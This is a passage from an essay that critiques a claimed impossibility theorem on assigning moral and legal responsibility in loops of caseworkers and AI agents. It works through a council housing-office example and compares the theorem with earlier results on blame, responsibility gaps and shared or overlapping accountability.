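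The foresight condition also rewards ignorance, because it uses what a person actually knew. A housing director who never opens the test reports would have a smaller maximum share than one who reads them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, avoid this by allowing the calculation to use the probability that the person should have assigned. In their example, a doctor who is too lazy to read a warning about a drug prescribes it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) includes a related axiom that greater ambiguity should not lower responsibility in future choices, since people might then have a reason to leave the ambiguity unresolved.

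### From information to probability

Step 2 of the proof also wrongly treats a limit on how much information a member has about the outcome as a limit on the probability the member can assign to it. People can often predict an outcome with very little information. Suppose the loop stops payments to nine in ten of the households it examines. The caseworker could know nothing about how the agents reason and still foresee a stop with 90% probability. At a compound autonomy of 0.8, the proof caps that probability at 20%.

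An appendix to the paper contains a formula that keeps the base rate:

foresight ≤ base rate + √(information / 2)

With no information and a base rate of 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 0.9, so three members could hold up to 2.7 between them and the contradiction would disappear. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that combining this formula with their model of how agents act gives the limit 1 − *a*, but they do not show how this eliminates the base rate.

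Another appendix bases its argument on how accurately members can predict an agent's action. It treats the part they can see as predictable and assumes that every guess about the rest would be wrong. But if the agent has two equally likely options, half of those guesses would be right. At a compound autonomy of 0.8, each member's accuracy would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and three members' shares of responsibility could again add up to more than the whole.

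The limit is more plausible for rare harms, since nobody would give them a high probability. But foresight of these harms is low because they are rare, as in the driver's case, so the conditions conflict even if the agents have no autonomy. The paper therefore does not show that autonomy makes responsibility impossible to assign.

A high probability is also a poor guide to blame. If a careless decision raised a family's chance of losing its flat from 90% to 92%, the foresight condition would allow the decision-maker a share of up to 0.92. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with its alternatives, which would give a degree of blame of 0.02 if the careful decision cost no more.

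### People outside the loop and software inside it

The housing director set the rules for matching but is not a member of the loop. Step 1 would give her no share of responsibility for an outcome that depends only on the loop's members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such outcomes exist because changing an outsider's action leaves the members' decision rules unchanged. But it can change the inputs to those rules. If the director lets the matching agent accept weaker matches, the caseworker may apply the same rule as before and approve more wrongful stops. The argument works only for a loop that no outsider influences, and an office is unlikely to build one.

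People do not ordinarily exclude outsiders from responsibility either. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants tended to hold developers causally responsible even when an AI played the leading role. They judged a developer who had skipped safety evaluations much like one who had ignored the results for profit. The experiments measured how people assign responsibility and are not evidence of who deserves it.

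Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility result depends heavily on excluding outsiders. They note that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if the causal condition requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. They associate this view with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but a council committee could reach it without drawing on either tradition, by asking who wrote the matching rule.

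Giving shares to software creates the opposite difficulty. At a compound autonomy of 0.5, the caseworker in the three-member loop can hold at most half of the responsibility, so a full assignment requires the two agents to hold the rest, although neither can answer to a forum. If only people could hold shares, a loop with one person would leave some responsibility unassigned at any autonomy above zero. Even in the hospital example, which the paper treats as safely governable, at least 17.5% of the responsibility would go to the software.

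Under the formula, larger loops are also easier to govern. At 0.8, a loop of three can hold only 0.6 of the responsibility, but a loop of five can hold all of it. The housing office could therefore bring its system within the limit by adding two people to the loop, even if they understood the agents no better than the caseworker does. This probably would not improve accountability, because it is hard to find out which of five officials made a decision.

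### Duties that do not depend on foresight

Even if its proof were sound, the theorem would not prevent a court from awarding the family compensation. Strict liability can make a producer pay for harm it could not have foreseen, so it does not require the foresight condition to be met. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's negligence without having contributed to the harm, so the causal condition need not be met either. Both rules decide who should bear a loss, and the law can have good reasons to place it on someone who is not to blame, such as their ability to insure against it.

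Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of completeness, because it holds each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But if three wrongdoers each owe the whole loss, their shares add up to three times the loss, even though the victim recovers it only once. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) that this rule reflects considerations other than the degree of blame.

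A person can also accept a duty in advance. If the agent owner agrees to investigate every wrongful stop and explain it to the council, she owes that explanation even for a stop she neither caused nor foresaw. The paper considers naming one human overseer in this way, but treats it as a breach of the causal and foresight conditions. That objection is fair if the overseer must take part of the blame, but not if she only has to explain what happened and put it right. *Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (2021) likewise distinguishes accountability from blameworthiness and liability. Explanations also don't have to be divided into shares that add up to one, so the director and the caseworker can each owe a full account of their own decisions.

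### Earlier results on groups

Tibebu and Shemtaga describe their theorem as the first impossibility result in AI governance. Related results appeared earlier, and some are better supported. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study yes-or-no decisions and call someone responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it at some point. They prove that when everyone can see all earlier choices, a decision procedure always leaves someone responsible if and only if every path through it includes a moment when one person can settle the outcome either way. They call this an elected dictatorship, though different people can hold that power on different paths.

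The main example is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires the president to give an order and two officers to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the president gives the order and the missiles don't launch, nobody is individually responsible, because no one could have guaranteed a launch.

If the housing office requires two caseworkers to sign before the agent stops a family's payments, each is responsible for any stop that goes ahead. If it requires two signatures for an emergency grant, both caseworkers may refuse, and then neither could have ensured the grant alone. The office can close this gap by giving a supervisor the final decision on every grant, whatever the caseworkers chose. Letting her decide only when they disagree would leave the gap open, because she would not get to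 decide when both refuse.

Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame. A caseworker who approves a stop based on a merged file counts as responsible because she could have refused, even though nothing in the file gave her a reason to. Naumov and Tao also analyse cases where people cannot see all the earlier choices. In those cases, a person counts as responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome, and the match with elected dictatorships is no longer exact.

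Other results concern shared responsibility. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any procedure that prevents responsibility from diffusing must be an elected dictatorship. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees show that, for a large class of situations, procedures without a dictator can ensure that someone is responsible only if responsibility can fragment, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome.

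Fragmentation may be acceptable. The director could answer for letting the agent accept weak matches, and the caseworker for ignoring an error that she could see. The council can question them without first deciding whether their shares are 70% and 30%. In an earlier paper, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees warned that claims of shortfalls in individual responsibility "in principle" are too quick. That warning applies well to this theorem, because one driver can break its conditions.

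### Shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga propose that, above the threshold, responsibility should belong to groups as well as to individuals. In the loop with a compound autonomy of 0.8, each member might hold 0.2 of the responsibility while the three together hold all of it. They leave the details to a later paper but suggest two mathematical tools.

One is a capacity, a measure that lets a group hold more than the sum of its members' shares. This removes the contradiction, because the individual shares no longer have to add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes a similar idea, in which blame for a harm does not attach to separate individuals. But the council would still have to decide who speaks for the group and who pays for its share, because calling the missing 0.4 collective settles neither question, especially when two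 of the group's three members are software.

The other tool, the Shapley value, divides a group's total among its members. It averages how much each member adds to every group they could join. Friedenberg and Halpern use it for a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone wanted passed. From one member's point of view, the committee's degree of blame is about 0.39 and her own is 0.073. If changing her vote had been less of a burden to her, her own blame would rise to 0.120 and the committee's would stay the same.

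The committee's total is below one because its members could have improved the bill's chances only by a limited amount, and doing so would have had downsides. The members' shares add up to that total, 0.39, so none of it is left unassigned. Under this approach, the driver's blame could also be 5% without leaving 95% for somebody else. But the Shapley value still cannot meet the original conditions. If it divided a total of one among three members, at least one would have a share of 1/3 or more, which exceeds the limit of 0.2.

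*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the conditions. It treats foreseeability as a yes-or-no question, judged by what a reasonable person in that role should have anticipated. Each individual's share of responsibility is then proportional to their causal contribution, and an institution takes the rest. The driver would no longer be limited to 5%, and the housing director could not reduce her share by avoiding the test reports.

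However, the scheme does not determine how much responsibility remains. If two people's contributions are in the ratio 3:2, they could hold 60% and 40%, or 30% and 20% with half left for an institution. Hu and colleagues say that the institution bears the remainder if it had the authority and capacity to close the gap but failed to. If no institution had that capacity, the remainder stays unassigned. Their experiments show that software can detect signs of failure before an agent finishes its task, but they do not test whether it divides responsibility correctly.

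Overlapping authorities, an idea from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, offer a more practical way to share responsibility. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines how communities managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Many succeeded for generations without a single ruler or private owner. Users helped make the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small. Larger systems often had several layers of authority, so a village could settle a local dispute while a wider body divided the water between villages.

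In the housing office's case, the tenants' panel could control whether the agent may stop payments, the city auditor could inspect the agent's decisions, and a regulator could deal with the supplier. If one of them missed a series of wrongly stopped payments, another might notice. Each body answers for how it used its own powers, including any failure to act, even if it was outside the loop, but this arrangement does not calculate anyone's share of responsibility.

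Ostrom's cases are an imperfect guide to AI agents. The farmers on an irrigation canal could often see who was taking too much water, and they expected to deal with one another for years. The model developer has never heard of the family and may serve thousands of other customers. With more authorities, each can also more easily assume that another is watching. The city would need to decide in advance which body must act first on a complaint and how long it has before the next takes over.
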